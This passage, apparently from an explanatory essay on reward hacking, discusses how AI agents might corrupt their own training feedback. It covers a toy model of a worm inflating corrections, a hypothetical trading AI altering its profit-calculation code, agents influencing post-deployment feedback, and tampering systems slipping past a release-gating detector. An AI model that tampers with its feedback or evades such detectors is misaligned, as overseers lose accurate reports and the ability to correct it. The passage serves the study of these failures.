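Designers can have people rate the answers that fooled the reward model and then retrain it on those ratings. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. Retraining also means the reward model is no longer frozen, so whoever can influence the new ratings can influence the model.

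The earlier toy model shows how this can go wrong. There the worm's estimate settled at g + e/(αp), so more frequent ground truth always helped. Now suppose that the worm can corrupt a share t of the corrections, and that each corrupted one is too high by b. The estimate then settles at

g + tb + e/(αp)

With a true value of 5, a learning rate of 0.1, an edit of 0.1 per step and accurate corrections at half of the steps, the estimate settles at 7. Suppose the designers add a second source of corrections, so that one arrives at every step, but the worm can now inflate a tenth of the corrections by 100. The estimate then settles at 16, much further from the true value, even though the worm gets twice as many corrections.

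Cutting off all corrections isn't safe either. If the food in a patch of sand runs out, a frozen predictor will keep scoring the patch at 5, and a worm that trusts it will starve, just as a wireheading worm would. MONA has a milder version of this problem. Its overseer must not score actions by their results, so an overseer who wrongly expects a plan to work may keep approving it.

Designers might look for ground truth that is hard to fake, but it tends to be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and makes subtle changes to the program that calculates its profits. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, so its owners might believe they are worth a million dollars when they would sell for only ten. Selling everything would reveal the problem, but it would cost too much to do often.

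Another compromise is to train the agent only on records from before it started acting, since it can't tamper with feedback that people have already collected. But developers usually want to improve a system after deploying it, so they collect new records, retrain it and redeploy it. By the second round, the records include feedback that the agent had a chance to influence. An agent that judges changes by its current values may also have a reason to influence that feedback, even if the resulting correction would have been right.

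In Byrnes's model, the brain's predictors keep learning, but the innate circuits that correct them are fixed, so a hungry animal can't make those circuits register a meal just by thinking it has eaten. Designers can copy this to some extent by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that check the facts directly. But experience doesn't correct the weaknesses of fixed circuits. Cocaine, for example, has the same effect on the brain's reward system however often it harms the person who takes it.

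Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector only to decide whether to release a system, not to train it, so that training can't find the detector's mistakes. But if a system fails the test, its developers will probably change something and try again. Suppose every version they build tampers and the detector misses one tampering system in twenty. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is slightly over half. The developers could retrain the detector on the versions that failed, but to correct what it misses, they would need another way to find examples of tampering that it had let through.
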